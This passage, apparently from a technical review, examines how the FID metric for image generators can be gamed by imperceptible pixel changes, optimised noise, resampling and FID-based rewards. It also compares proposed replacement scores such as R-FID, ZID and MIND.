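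FID then adds up the movements of 2,048 features over all the images. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the features are independent with variance 1, and that an attack raises every feature of every image by 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation. The covariance does not change, but the mean term becomes 2,048 × 0.1², or about 20.5, which is a large gap between two generators. If each feature of each image instead moves by 0.1 up or down at random, then over 50,000 images the shifts almost cancel in the mean and slightly increase the variance. FID is then about 0.05, roughly 400 times smaller than when all the shifts go in the same direction.

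Mathiasen and Hvilshøj's attack coordinates the changes across images because the part of the FID gradient that comes from the mean is identical for every image in the batch. Alfarra and colleagues treated each image separately, but still described their objective as indirectly increasing the mean term. The features of these images probably shift in similar directions because Inception's features are averages of activations that cannot be negative, so a feature near zero can rise but can barely fall.

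The ImageNet score also gives a minimum for how far the features moved, because FID can never exceed the average squared distance between the images' features before and after the change. An FID of 7,929 therefore means that the tiny pixel changes moved the features at the last pooling layer by a root-mean-square distance of at least 89, or about 2 per feature.

### Whether an invisible change can improve the score

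Alfarra and colleagues wrote that GAN designers could improve their scores by adding imperceptible perturbations to their images, but they did not test this. The only attacks in their paper that improved a score started from random noise and let the pixels change without limit.

The distances involved suggest that small pixel changes should be able to improve the score. Lowering a generator's FID from 3.31 to zero requires moving its features by a root-mean-square distance of only √3.31, or about 1.8. The attack on ImageNet moved features about fifty times as far with pixel changes of at most 0.01. This comparison is a little too favourable, because the attack could use whichever direction was easiest for each image, while improving the score requires particular directions.

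Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, came closer to a test. They started with 4,096 copies of one image, a set with no variety at all, and gave every copy its own target in feature space. They chose the targets so that together they had the mean and covariance of the real features:

1. Compute the real mean μ and covariance Σ, and find the 2,048 directions (eigenvectors) u along which the real features vary independently, with variances λ.
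2. For each direction, set two targets at μ + a·u and μ − a·u, where a is the square root of the total variance tr(Σ).
3. Give each target the weight λ/(2 tr(Σ)), so that directions with more variance count for more.
4. Adjust the pixels of each copy until its features are as close as possible to its target.

If every copy reached its target, the weighted set would have an FID of exactly zero. For a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the recipe puts half the values at +1 and half at −1, as in the earlier example.

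The 4,096 copies did not quite reach their targets, but FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value and the mean term to 2.6%. The copies would still have looked identical to a viewer. In the examples shown, the difference between the original and the altered image became visible only after Berthet and colleagues multiplied it by 100. The mean was probably easier to match because that takes one common shift, while matching the covariance takes the right spread in 2,048 directions at once.

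This shows that invisible changes can improve FID, but the test started from a set of identical images, whose FID is so high that a ninth of it may still be poor. An attack on a good generator would have to remove a small remaining error without adding new ones. In the closest experiment, *AdvFD* added one learned pattern to all of a generator's images and cut its FID from 3.31 to 2.56, but the pattern was visible.

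Berthet and colleagues proposed a score, also called MIND, that compares more than the mean and covariance. It projects both sets of features onto random directions, sorts the values along each direction and measures the gaps between the sorted lists. In the same attack, MIND fell to 31.1% of its starting value, a large drop but a smaller one than FID's. The attack's targets were designed to match a mean and a covariance, so an attack aimed at MIND might lower it further.

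### Attacks through StyleGAN2's input

An attacker can also perturb the random vector z from which the generator makes each image, instead of changing the pixels. This gives less control, because the result is always an image the generator can produce. Alfarra and colleagues tried this on StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on the FFHQ collection of face photographs, and computed each score from 70,000 generated images.

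StyleGAN2 first converts z to a second vector w. Truncation then replaces w with αw + (1 − α)w*, where w* is a fixed vector. Lower values of α pull w towards w* and give cleaner but less varied faces. FID was 21.81 at α = 0.7, 2.65 at α = 1.0 and 9.31 at α = 1.3, although the faces at 0.7 had the fewest artifacts. Alfarra and colleagues took this as evidence that FID does not reflect visual quality. That is true, but it is not necessarily a fault, because FID is also supposed to penalise the loss of variety that truncation causes.

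Alfarra and colleagues then searched for a change to z, of any size, that moved the features of the generated face as far as possible from those of a real one. The changes they found were small, which they attributed to a small step size and a moderate number of steps. FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68 at α = 1.0 and from 21.33 to 34.10 at α = 0.7. A shorter, 20-step attack on w raised it from 2.65 to 6.42 at α = 1.0.

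These attacks made the score worse, but at α = 1.0 they also left obvious artifacts in the faces, so FID moved in the right direction. They are better evidence that StyleGAN2 is fragile than that FID is. The case against FID rests on comparing the two attacked sets. The faces at α = 0.7 still looked good and scored 34.10, while the damaged faces at α = 1.0 scored slightly better, at 31.68. Some of that gap is again the penalty for reduced variety, but a user choosing between the sets by FID would have picked the damaged one.

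### R-FID and its price

Alfarra and colleagues proposed keeping the FID formula but replacing the network. Their R-FID uses an Inception trained from scratch on ImageNet with adversarial training. At every training step, an attack alters the images to increase the network's error, with the total change limited by a budget κ, and the network then learns to classify the altered images correctly. They trained versions with κ = 64 and κ = 128. The larger budget makes the network more resistant to such changes but less accurate on unaltered images.

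R-FID was much less sensitive to the pixel attack than FID. With ε = 0.01 on ImageNet, the attack that had raised FID to 7,929 raised R-FID to 21.0 at κ = 64 and to 4.5 at κ = 128. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding scores were 1.5 and 0.3. R-FID was also harder to lower artificially. Noise images optimised in the way that had given an FID of 1.05 got an R-FID of 340. The same network also made the Inception Score less sensitive to the attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, the score fell from 9.94 to 3.91, compared with a fall from 11.54 to 2.50 for the ordinary version.

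The two scales are not directly comparable because R-FID comes from a different network. A fairer check is to compare R-FID under attack with R-FID under Gaussian noise, which Alfarra and colleagues also measured for κ = 128. The attack at ε = 0.01 raised R-FID to 4.5, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised it to 16.65. But the attack at ε = 0.02 raised it to 92.1, more than the 61.33 from noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is ten times as large if both use the same pixel scale. At ε = 0.03 the attack raised it to 264.6, while the strongest noise they tried, with a standard deviation of 0.4, raised it to only 198.3. An attacker therefore needed a larger change to move R-FID than to move FID, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but beyond that size R-FID was still far more sensitive to chosen changes than to random ones.

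For the attacks on z, Alfarra and colleagues stressed that R-FID rose by 44% while FID rose by 1,000%. They attributed the 44% rise to κ = 64 and α = 0.7, but their scores show that rise only for κ = 128 and α = 1.0.

| Score | α | Before | After | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FID | 0.7 | 21.33 | 34.10 | 60% |
| FID | 1.0 | 2.65 | 31.68 | 1,095% |
| R-FID, κ = 64 | 0.7 | 98.3 | 128.1 | 30% |
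| R-FID, κ = 64 | 1.0 | 88.1 | 157.8 | 79% |
| R-FID, κ = 128 | 0.7 | 119.9 | 126.6 | 6% |
| R-FID, κ = 128 | 1.0 | 113.8 | 162.8 | 43% |

R-FID looks better in percentage terms mostly because it starts so high. StyleGAN2's faces, which people find realistic, got an R-FID of 113.8 without any attack. Alfarra and colleagues saw this as a strength because R-FID separates generated from real images more sharply. They also showed that R-FID can be low, with two halves of FFHQ scoring only 0.006. But a score made up mostly of one large, nearly constant gap is not much use for telling generators apart. Changing α from 1.0 to 0.7 multiplied FID by eight but raised R-FID at κ = 128 by only 5%.

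The attack on w is the clearest example of this drawback. R-FID rose only from 113.8 to 114.3, which Alfarra and colleagues counted as robustness, although they also reported that the faces had become visibly worse. R-FID therefore barely reflected the loss of image quality it is supposed to measure.

Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. Their version computed a two-step attack for every batch over 90 epochs of ImageNet, which takes roughly three times as many forward and backward passes. The loss of accuracy has persisted in later work with other networks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied the same idea to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how similar two images look. Its adversarially trained versions resisted attacks but classified unaltered images less accurately.

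Chen points out that R-FID still relies on only a mean and a covariance, and Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that they had worked only on the network. Nobody seems to have tried to fool R-FID with targets like those of Berthet and colleagues. Almost all the evidence that R-FID resists attack comes from the paper that introduced it, which ran attacks for at most 100 steps.

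## Noise images that score better than real ones

An optimiser that can change pixels without limit can start from noise instead of a photograph. For each real photograph, Alfarra and colleagues took a random noise image and used 100 steps of gradient descent to bring its Inception features close to the photograph's. The results still looked like noise, but they had an FID of 1.05 on ImageNet and 9.94 on CIFAR-10. ImageNet may have been easier because its images are larger. A 224×224 image has about 73 adjustable pixel values per Inception feature, while a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 1.5.

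Alfarra and colleagues also pushed noise images towards randomly chosen classes, which gave an Inception Score of 94.87 on CIFAR-10, about eight times that of the real photographs. The noise did not beat real images on FID, because the reference was the same set of photographs whose features the noise imitated, and those photographs score zero against themselves. Chen's experiment added a comparison with real photographs that were not in the reference.

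### Fitting a whole set at once

Chen started with 512 noise images of 64×64 pixels and adjusted them together, keeping Inception fixed, until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of an ImageNet reference. Only the statistics of the whole set counted, so no image had to match a particular photograph. The images remained unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 that held-out ImageNet photographs scored against the same reference. Optimised noise also scored better than real images when the experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10.

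Chen also built a version without images, using 2,500 artificial feature vectors in two clusters, rescaled so that their mean and covariance equalled those of a sample of real features.

| Test | FID of the fitted set | FID of held-out real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 noise images, ImageNet | 24.7 | 58.6 |
| 512 noise images, CIFAR-10 | 31.1 | 76.0 |
| 2,500 feature vectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 19.5 |
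| 2,500 feature vectors, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.002 | 25.9 |

Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares how similar images are within each of two sets with how similar they are across the sets, using a cubic polynomial of their Inception features. Bińkowski and colleagues proposed it partly because its usual estimate does not rise when the sample is small. The estimate is correct on average, so it can be slightly negative when two sets are very close. On ImageNet, Chen's noise images got a KID of −0.00005 and the held-out photographs got 0.00001, both effectively zero. A diffusion model Chen tested on CIFAR-10 got 0.0148, though with different Inception code. KID therefore did no better than FID at distinguishing the noise from photographs.

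### Why the real photographs scored 58.6

Almost all of the 58.6 is small-sample error, since both sets contained real ImageNet photographs and the real-image baseline is only 1.68 with 50,000 images. The noise images avoided much of this error because the optimiser fitted them to the reference itself, including any accidental features of its photographs, and a perfect fit would have scored zero.

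If the noise were scored against the held-out photographs instead, noise with exactly the reference's mean and covariance would get 58.6, the same as the reference photographs, and would lose its advantage. The actual fit was not exact, so the noise images' score is harder to predict. Because the square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, the FIDs between the reference and each of the other two sets limit that score to between 7 and 159. Chen pointed out that the images were fitted to the reference that scored them, but did not report testing them against a fresh one.

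In another control, Chen fitted a Gaussian to a reference sample of 2,500 real feature vectors, reduced to 128 dimensions, and drew 2,500 new vectors from it. On CIFAR-10, these draws got an FID of 1.16, better than the 2.52 of held-out real features. In all four combinations of two datasets and two feature networks, the draws' FID was a little under half that of the real features. This is because comparing two real samples involves sampling error from both, whereas comparing the draws with the reference involves only the draws' error. The noise images' scores were also a little over 40% of the real ones, so any set whose statistics came from the reference would be expected to have a similar advantage.

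The two-cluster features in Chen's larger test, which only tied with held-out real features, lacked this advantage because Chen drew them afresh from a distribution that matched real features in general, not one particular sample. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on images, with tens of thousands of noise images and an independent reference.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a set of unrecognisable images can match a reference's mean and covariance about as closely as real photographs do at that sample size. It is only weak evidence that noise could beat real photographs under the standard protocol, where the score to beat is much lower, at 1.68.

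### What any mean and covariance leave undetermined

Chen's proof that every distribution P with finite, nonzero covariance shares its mean and covariance with a different distribution Q has two cases:

1. If P is not Gaussian, let Q be the Gaussian with P's mean and covariance.
2. If P is Gaussian, find the directions along which it varies independently. In each of them, toss a fair coin and place the point one standard deviation above or below the mean. The mean and variance stay the same, and independent tosses keep the directions uncorrelated. But Q can take only a finite number of values, so it is not Gaussian.

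With one feature, the second case is the earlier example of features at +1 and −1. The covariance has to be nonzero because otherwise every image has the same features and the mean determines the whole distribution.

Chen presents the result as a general statement of something already known. KID has a similar limit, because it is zero whenever the two distributions' moments agree up to the third order. The coin-toss distribution meets that condition too, since it and the Gaussian are both symmetric.

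The proof does not guarantee that any image has the features Q requires. The pixel experiment partly addresses this, but it exploits weaknesses in both Inception and the reduction of features to a mean and covariance. The noise that Alfarra and colleagues made exploited only Inception. A better way of comparing feature distributions can detect noise like Chen's, but not noise with the same features as a photograph.

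### ZID

Chen proposed such a comparison, the Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic (ZID). It works on pairs of images:

1. Pool the features of both sets and compute how similar each pair of images is.
2. Add up the similarities of the pairs within the real set and, separately, of those within the generated set.
3. Compare the two totals with what randomly assigned labels would give. If both are higher than chance, the sets probably lie in different places. If one is higher and the other lower, one set is more tightly packed.
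4. Express both comparisons in standard deviations, and repeat the procedure with two other measures of similarity. One of the three measures uses the ranking of each image's nearest neighbours, and the other two use a Gaussian function of distance, one broad and one narrow.
5. Combine the six results so that a single extreme one can produce a high score, then shuffle the labels many times to see how often chance alone does as well.

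A higher ZID score means a larger difference from the reference. The noise images for ImageNet scored 17.2 and the held-out photographs 0.86, and none of 499 random relabellings of the noise images and the reference reached 17.2. A score that high requires at least one of the six results to be more than five standard deviations from chance. By ZID's broad measure of spread, the noise images were too alike, but by its narrow measure, they had too few very close pairs. For the two-cluster features with 2,000 samples, the median score was 84.3, compared with 0.32 for real features.

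This shows that ZID can detect a set with matched moments, but a researcher who ranked sets by ZID might well have put the noise first. The lowest ZID score was 328 for 450 images from BigGAN and about 600 for 500 images of a single class from the diffusion model DiT-XL/2. The noise images scored about 19 times lower than BigGAN's pictures at a similar sample size. However, Chen advises comparing scores only when the sample size, reference and preprocessing are the same, and the BigGAN and DiT tests used other references and Inception code.

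### MIND

MIND, short for Monge Inception Distance, is the score based on sorted projections that Berthet and colleagues proposed. With n images in each set, M random directions (typically 1,000), and x₍ⱼ₎ and y₍ⱼ₎ as the j-th smallest real and generated values along a direction,

MIND = (3d/(nM)) · Σ (x₍ⱼ₎ − y₍ⱼ₎)²

where the sum runs over all directions and all positions j, and d is the number of features. Without the factor 3d, this is the squared sliced Wasserstein distance. The factor brings the scores close to the usual size of FID. Berthet and colleagues recommend 5,000 images, a tenth of the usual number for FID, because MIND does not need a covariance matrix. It has also reached the software that researchers use for scoring: torch-fidelity's *Changelog* lists it among the additions to the library's next version.

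In theory, MIND is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If half the features are at +1 and half at −1, FID against N(0, 1) is zero because the mean and variance match, but the average squared gap between the sorted values of the two distributions is 0.40 and MIND is 1.2.

With 2,048 features the protection can be much weaker. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and the generated set again follows the coin-toss construction. Projecting onto a random direction sums contributions from all 2,048 features, and a sum of many independent contributions is close to normal even when each feature is only +1 or −1. MIND is then about 0.0005, compared with about 61 when every feature is shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. Real Inception features vary much more in some directions than in others, which leaves fewer effective contributions and makes unusual shapes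 easier to detect.

The attack on copies of one image left 31.1% of the original MIND. Berthet and colleagues also tried a sliced version of FID, which compares only the mean and standard deviation along each direction, and 4.2% of it remained. For a set of identical images, this score and MIND differ only by the factor 3d, so the two were equivalent at the start. Most of the remaining MIND therefore probably came from the shapes of the projected distributions, which sliced FID ignores.

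Another score in the same test, a kernel distance with a Gaussian kernel, is also zero only for identical distributions, but it still fell to 12.2% of its starting value, almost as far as FID.

Chen tested MIND, FID and ZID on real CIFAR-10 features altered in eight ways at increasing severity. The average rank correlation between score and severity was 0.53 for MIND, 0.27 for FID and 0.83 for ZID. For at least one kind of alteration, MIND's correlation was about zero. The tests used 200 samples, far fewer than the 5,000 that Berthet and colleagues recommend. Chen designed both ZID and the comparison.

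### Optimising the replacements themselves

Chen and Berthet and colleagues each propose a new score, but neither paper reports an attack designed against its own score. The evidence that these scores resist gaming therefore comes from attacks designed against FID.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to training against MIND, in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*. They continued training one pretrained generator for 100 steps with each of several losses, including a sliced Wasserstein loss with 128 random directions. The features came from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. They measured the sliced Wasserstein distance between generated and real images and divided it by the distance for held-out photographs, so real images score 1.

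The generator trained on the sliced Wasserstein loss improved, but its final sliced Wasserstein score was worse than those of the generators trained on the Fréchet distance and on the three kernel distances. Feng and colleagues point out that sorting compares each batch with another batch of real images rather than the full dataset, which makes the target noisy. The distance is therefore a poor loss over 100 steps, but this result doesn't show what a longer attack on the pixels could do.

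A generator can also reach a good sliced Wasserstein score without training on it. Feng and colleagues trained the same generator for 1,000 steps using only a kernel distance in DINOv2 features. Its sliced Wasserstein score in those features fell from 1.81 to 1.01, nearly the level of real photographs. Some classes, such as lizards, became hard to tell from photographs, but the typewriters still had implausible keys.

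## Lowering FID while the generator stays frozen

The noise images scored well because the optimiser could set every pixel. Two other experiments gave it much less control and left a trained generator's weights unchanged. One used FID to choose which finished images to keep, and the other used it to steer how the generator built each image. In both, the generator could have produced every image anyway.

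### How close Inception features are to ImageNet classes

Inception-v3 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes by multiplying its 2,048 features by a matrix and adding a constant. Training therefore shaped the features so that this single step could classify images. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) computed FID from the features and again from the class scores for many snapshots of StyleGAN2 during training, and found that the two versions correlated almost perfectly.

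This matters most for pictures of things that have no ImageNet class. ImageNet has no "person" or "face" category, so Inception's response to a portrait depends on other things in the picture that resemble its classes. To see which parts of a picture affect FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and differentiated FID with respect to Inception's last feature maps, which still record position on an 8×8 grid. In generated pictures of faces, the most influential areas were typically outside the face, on the object that Inception had predicted, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. In pictures of cats, which do have ImageNet classes, these areas fell much more on the animal. As a check, the researchers added noise to the more influential half of the pixels, and FID rose more than when they added it to the other half.

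They call these incidental responses fringe features. A face generator gets a low FID only if seat belts and bow ties appear about as often in its images as in the real photographs, and one can match those frequencies without improving the faces.

### Matching the mix of predicted classes

The simplest way to lower FID without changing the generator uses only Inception's top predicted class for each image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how many of 50,000 real photographs Inception assigned to each class. They then drew images from StyleGAN2 and discarded any whose class had already reached its count from the real photographs. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

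The choice of class labels can also lower FID in ordinary evaluations. The usual test of an ImageNet generator draws a random class label for each of the 50,000 images. *AlphaFlow* (2025) reports that generating exactly 50 images of each class instead cuts FID by up to 10%, while Fréchet distances in DINOv2 and CLIP features barely change. If two papers follow different conventions, their FIDs for the same generator can therefore differ by several times the gap that retraining usually causes.

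### Choosing images by gradient descent on FID

Matching the top class ignores the other things Inception detects in a picture. For a stronger version, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues optimised FID itself:

1. Generate 250,000 candidate images and compute their Inception features.
2. Give every candidate a positive weight, and compute the mean and covariance of the weighted set.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise the FID between the weighted set and 50,000 real photographs. This took about 100,000 iterations, or 48 hours on one GPU.
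4. Use the weights as probabilities and draw 50,000 images, allowing repeats.

Suppose one feature is 1 when an image contains a seat belt and 0 otherwise. If 10% of real photographs but only 5% of generated images contain a seat belt, the feature adds 0.0092 to FID. Giving each generated seat-belt image 2.11 times the weight of the others brings seat belts to 10% of the weighted set and reduces the contribution to zero. The optimiser does this for 2,048 features and their covariances at once.

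| Dataset | FID, random images | FID, top class matched | FID, optimised weights | CLIP distance, top class matched | CLIP distance, optimised weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −0.7% | −4.3% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −1.2% | −10.7% |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −0.3% | −5.4% |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −1.1% | −11.1% |
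| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −2.1% | −4.9% |

The last two columns give the change in Fréchet distance computed from CLIP features, which were not used in the selection. The dogs improved least, perhaps because there were only 25,000 candidates to choose from.

The weights were fitted to one particular set of real photographs, so some of the drop in FID could come from matching chance features of that sample, as Chen's noise images did. On FFHQ, this effect is too small to explain the 3.5-point drop. StyleGAN2 scored 8.31 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. If the excess FID from small samples is inversely proportional to sample size, as Chong and Forsyth found, it accounts for only about 0.75 of the 5.30.

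The class predictions explain most of the rest. In another run, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced each image's features with a list of its N most probable classes, without the probabilities, and optimised the weights to match how often those classes occurred together. FID fell quickly even for small N and levelled off only slightly above the result from the full features. Classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

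Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, selected images while generating them. They started with 1,024 random images from SiT-XL, a diffusion-type model, then repeatedly generated several candidate batches and kept the one that gave the lowest running FID, until they had 50,000 images. FID improved substantially, but they call this only a proof of concept because the selection uses the same score as the final test. When they instead picked each image for how confidently CLIP or DINO classified it, the Inception Score kept rising, but FID eventually got worse because the images became less varied.

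### Whether the chosen images were better

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found little improvement in the images after resampling. Random samples from before and after looked much alike. They also compared the tenth of the images with the largest weights with the tenth with the smallest. Both groups contained realistic faces and faces with obvious artifacts, in roughly equal proportions, so the optimiser had not simply discarded the bad images.

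The Fréchet distance fell less when it was measured with features from networks whose training had less to do with ImageNet classes. For FFHQ, FID, which uses features from the ImageNet classifier Inception, fell by 66%. The distance fell by 37% with features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, by 13% with SwAV, a network trained without labels, and by 4% with CLIP.

CLIP distance can differ by far more than 4% when image quality differs, which makes it less likely that the 4% drop reflects a real improvement. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet. The two had similar FIDs on faces, but StyleGAN2's CLIP distance was about 40% lower and its faces had visibly fewer distortions, in line with an earlier human study. The comparison also suggests that training can exploit the loophole by accident,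 if a pretrained discriminator leads the generator to copy the ImageNet-like details of the training photographs.

A better way of comparing distributions would not have revealed the resampling. The optimised weights lowered KID by 87% to 96%, although the optimiser never used KID. A version of KID with a Gaussian kernel, which compares whole distributions, fell by about as much. The weakness is in the Inception features, so the proposals by Chen and by Berthet and colleagues, which keep Inception, would probably share it.

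Resampling did improve the sets somewhat, since the share of faces with bow ties is closer to what a good generator should produce. That may be part of why the CLIP distance fell at all. But the 66% drop in FID overstates the improvement. The evidence on quality would be firmer if people had rated the resampled sets without knowing which was which.

### A reward for each image: FIDgrad

Erbach and colleagues also kept the generator frozen, but they changed how it makes each image. Their generator, MAR-B, divides an image into a 16×16 grid of patches, all blank at first. In each of 64 rounds, it fills in one to seven patches, conditioned on those already filled in. The order in which it fills them affects the results in practice, though it would not if the model had learned these conditional distributions perfectly. In *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (2024), which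 introduced MAR, switching an autoregressive model from row-by-row to random order cut its FID from 19.23 to 13.07.

MAR-B normally uses a random order. Erbach and colleagues trained a second network, the policy, to choose the next patches. To train it on FID they needed a score for each picture, and FID scores only whole sets. Their reward, FIDgrad, is the rate at which FID falls when one gives a little more probability to an image with features z:

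r(z) = −2(μg − μr)·u − uᵀ(I − B)u + tr[(I − B)Σg], where u = z − μg

B is the same matrix as in the gradient for one image's features. The first term is positive for images that move the generator's mean towards the real images' mean. The second does the same for the spread, and the third is a constant that makes the reward average zero over the generator's images.

In the earlier example, where a fifth of the generated dogs had no head, FIDgrad gives a reward of −0.26 to a headless dog, 0.07 to a dog with one head and 0.63 to a dog with two. If the frozen generator ever draws a two-headed dog, that image gets almost ten times the reward of a normal dog.

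The resampling experiment also uses r(z), although Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not write it that way. Their optimiser adjusts the logarithm of each image's weight, and the gradient of FID with respect to that logarithm is −p·r(z), where p is the image's share of the total weight. Resampling uses r to show an existing image more often, while the other experiment uses it to make the choices that led to the image more likely.

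Those choices are discrete, so the policy learns by reinforcement learning, with no gradient passing through the generator or Inception:

1. For one class label and one set of random noise, MAR-B makes eight images, each with patch orders drawn from the policy.
2. Each image gets its FIDgrad reward. The generated mean and covariance are moving averages that start from about 50,000 images, an idea Erbach and colleagues share with the FD-loss of Yang and colleagues.
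3. The policy makes the choices behind above-average images in the group more likely, and the others less likely.

Training used 11.3 million generated images and about 30% as much computation as pretraining MAR-B. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a similar reward to tune an autoregressive generator, recomputing FID with each image left out.

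### MAR-B's scores

The policy can also erase a patch it has already filled and refill it later, when more of the picture is there. Erbach and colleagues trained it with eight erasures per image and tested it with up to 32. Besides FID, they report FDr-5, which they adapted from Yang and colleagues. FDr-5 is the average, over five feature spaces, of the generator's Fréchet distance divided by that of real validation photographs, so real images score 1. None of the five is Inception, so all of them are held-out feature spaces.

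| Order of patches | Erasures per image | FID | FDr-5 | Inception Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0 | 4.09 | 13.69 | 181.2 |
| Random | 32, random patches | 3.80 | 12.82 | 185.9 |
| Learned | 0 | 2.78 | 13.28 | 206.6 |
| Learned | 32, random patches | 2.76 | 12.68 | 209.0 |
| Learned | 32, chosen by the policy | 2.70 | 12.47 | 212.6 |

Learning the order lowered FID by 32%, far more than chance could explain. Extra computation does not explain the drop either. The policy adds 12% to the sampling time, and random order still scored an FID of 4.08 when given enough extra rounds to match that time.

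The further drop in FID from 2.78 to 2.70 is much less certain. FID fell gradually as the number of erasures rose, which suggests a small but real effect. When Erbach and colleagues continued training with three different seeds, letting the policy choose what to erase lowered FID by 0.02 ± 0.05 compared with erasing at random, which is indistinguishable from zero. The advantage in FDr-5 was 0.19 ± 0.02 and appeared with every seed.

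The other metrics also improved, but they give only limited support to the FID result. The Inception Score is computed with the same network as the reward. The learned order lowered FDr-5 by only 3%, while erasing patches at random under a random order lowered it by 6%. Most of the gain in held-out feature spaces therefore came from revision, which needs no training on FID. Erbach and colleagues report no human ratings of the MAR-B images, and they ran their tests without guidance towards the class label. With guidance, the larger MAR-L scores 1.80 in tests by Yang and colleagues, so the policy may have corrected weaknesses that guidance would also correct.

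### Choosing images and changing them

Resampling does not change any image, so a lower FID means only that the mix of images is closer to the real one in Inception's feature space. A randomly chosen image is as likely as before to contain an artifact. A learned order produces a different image from the same noise, so a lower FID could mean that the image is better. The lower FID cannot come from a better mix of requested classes, because every set in the table has 50 images per class.

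The policy still selects, but in a less obvious way. It receives the random noise that the generator will use to fill each patch. When Erbach and colleagues gave it unrelated noise, FID went back to 4.09 and FDr-5 to 13.72, no better than random order. So the policy had not learned an order that works well in general, such as starting in the middle. It seems to predict what each fill would produce and steer towards outcomes that earn a high reward. This resembles picking the best of many candidates without generating them all. Erbach and colleagues point out that a policy trained without access to the noise might have learned something more general.

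There is some evidence that the learned orders are also useful for fine-tuning. Erbach and colleagues fine-tuned MAR-B for 20 epochs on real images, hiding patches according to the policy's orders. The tuned model improved even when generating in random order, with an FDr-5 of 12.99, compared with 13.82 for a control tuned on random orders.

Both experiments improved FID far more than they improved distances in held-out features. Resampling faces cut FID by 66% and the CLIP distance by 4%, while learning the order cut FID by 32% and FDr-5 by 3%. The two improvements can be much closer when FID is used to change the generator's weights. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used FID as a reinforcement-learning reward for a SiT model, lowering its FID by 30%, from 8.30 to 5.77, and its Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features by 28%. The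 comparison is rough because the generators and the held-out measures differ, but it suggests that the gain from ordering is mostly specific to Inception.

A direct test would be easy because each learned-order image has a counterpart with the same class and noise but a random order, so people could judge the two side by side. Erbach and colleagues print pairs for a few classes but did not collect ratings.

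## Training on the statistics of 50,000 images

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues trained generators with FID as the only loss and no discriminator. A small batch gives a misleading score, so their method, FD-loss, computes the Fréchet distance over a large population of recent images, typically tens of thousands, but sends gradients only through the 1,024 images of the current batch.

An example with one feature shows why this helps. Suppose the feature follows N(0, 1) for both real and generated images, so the generator is already perfect, and a batch of two generated images happens to have the values 0.5 and 1.5. The batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so a loss computed from it alone would pull the two values towards −0.71 and 0.71, as if the generator's distribution were shifted and too narrow. The mean and standard deviation of 50,000 images would be very close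 to 0 and 1, so each value's target would be almost the same as the value itself, and the generator would barely change.

### Two ways to keep the statistics

Yang and colleagues start from a finished generator and train it further. They never show it a real image in this stage, only the mean and covariance of the real images' features. Each training step has four parts:

1. Generate 1,024 images from fresh noise and compute their features.
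2. Combine these features with a record of earlier ones, treating the record as a constant.
3. Compute the Fréchet distance between the combined statistics and the reference statistics, and pass its gradient back through the new images to the generator's weights.
4. Update the weights, then add the new features to the record.

The record can be a queue, which holds the features of the most recent N images and drops the oldest 1,024 whenever a new batch arrives. Or it can be a pair of moving averages, one of the features (μ) and one of their products (M, the second moment):

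μ ← βμ + (1 − β)μ_batch,  M ← βM + (1 − β)M_batch,  Σg = M − μμᵀ

With β = 0.999, each new batch gets a weight of 0.1%. Averaging M is better than averaging the batch covariances, which leave out the differences between batch means. For Inception, the two averages contain 4.2 million numbers however many images they summarise, while a queue of features from 50,000 images contains 102 million.

The gradient for one image keeps the form it had for a plain batch:

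∂FID/∂z = 2w[(μg − μr) + (I − B)(z − μg)]

Now μg and B come from the whole population, and w is the image's share of it, which is 1/N for a queue and (1 − β)/m for moving averages with m images per batch. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport theory to reach the same description, in which FD-loss moves each feature along the map that carries the generated Gaussian onto the real one.

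At β = 0.999, w is about one millionth, which makes the gradient tiny. This is not a problem because the AdamW optimiser divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size.

Treating the record as a constant introduces an approximation. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) analyses a similar loss on feature statistics and proves that the gradient is exact for the score computed with the queue held fixed. This gradient is not, in general, an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the generator's true distribution.

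### Warm start, eigenvalues and scaling

Before training, Yang and colleagues generate 50,000 images with the unmodified generator and compute the starting averages from them. If they use a queue instead, they generate enough images to fill it. Without this warm start, the first covariance would come from 1,024 images and have zero variance in about half of the 2,048 directions in Inception's feature space.

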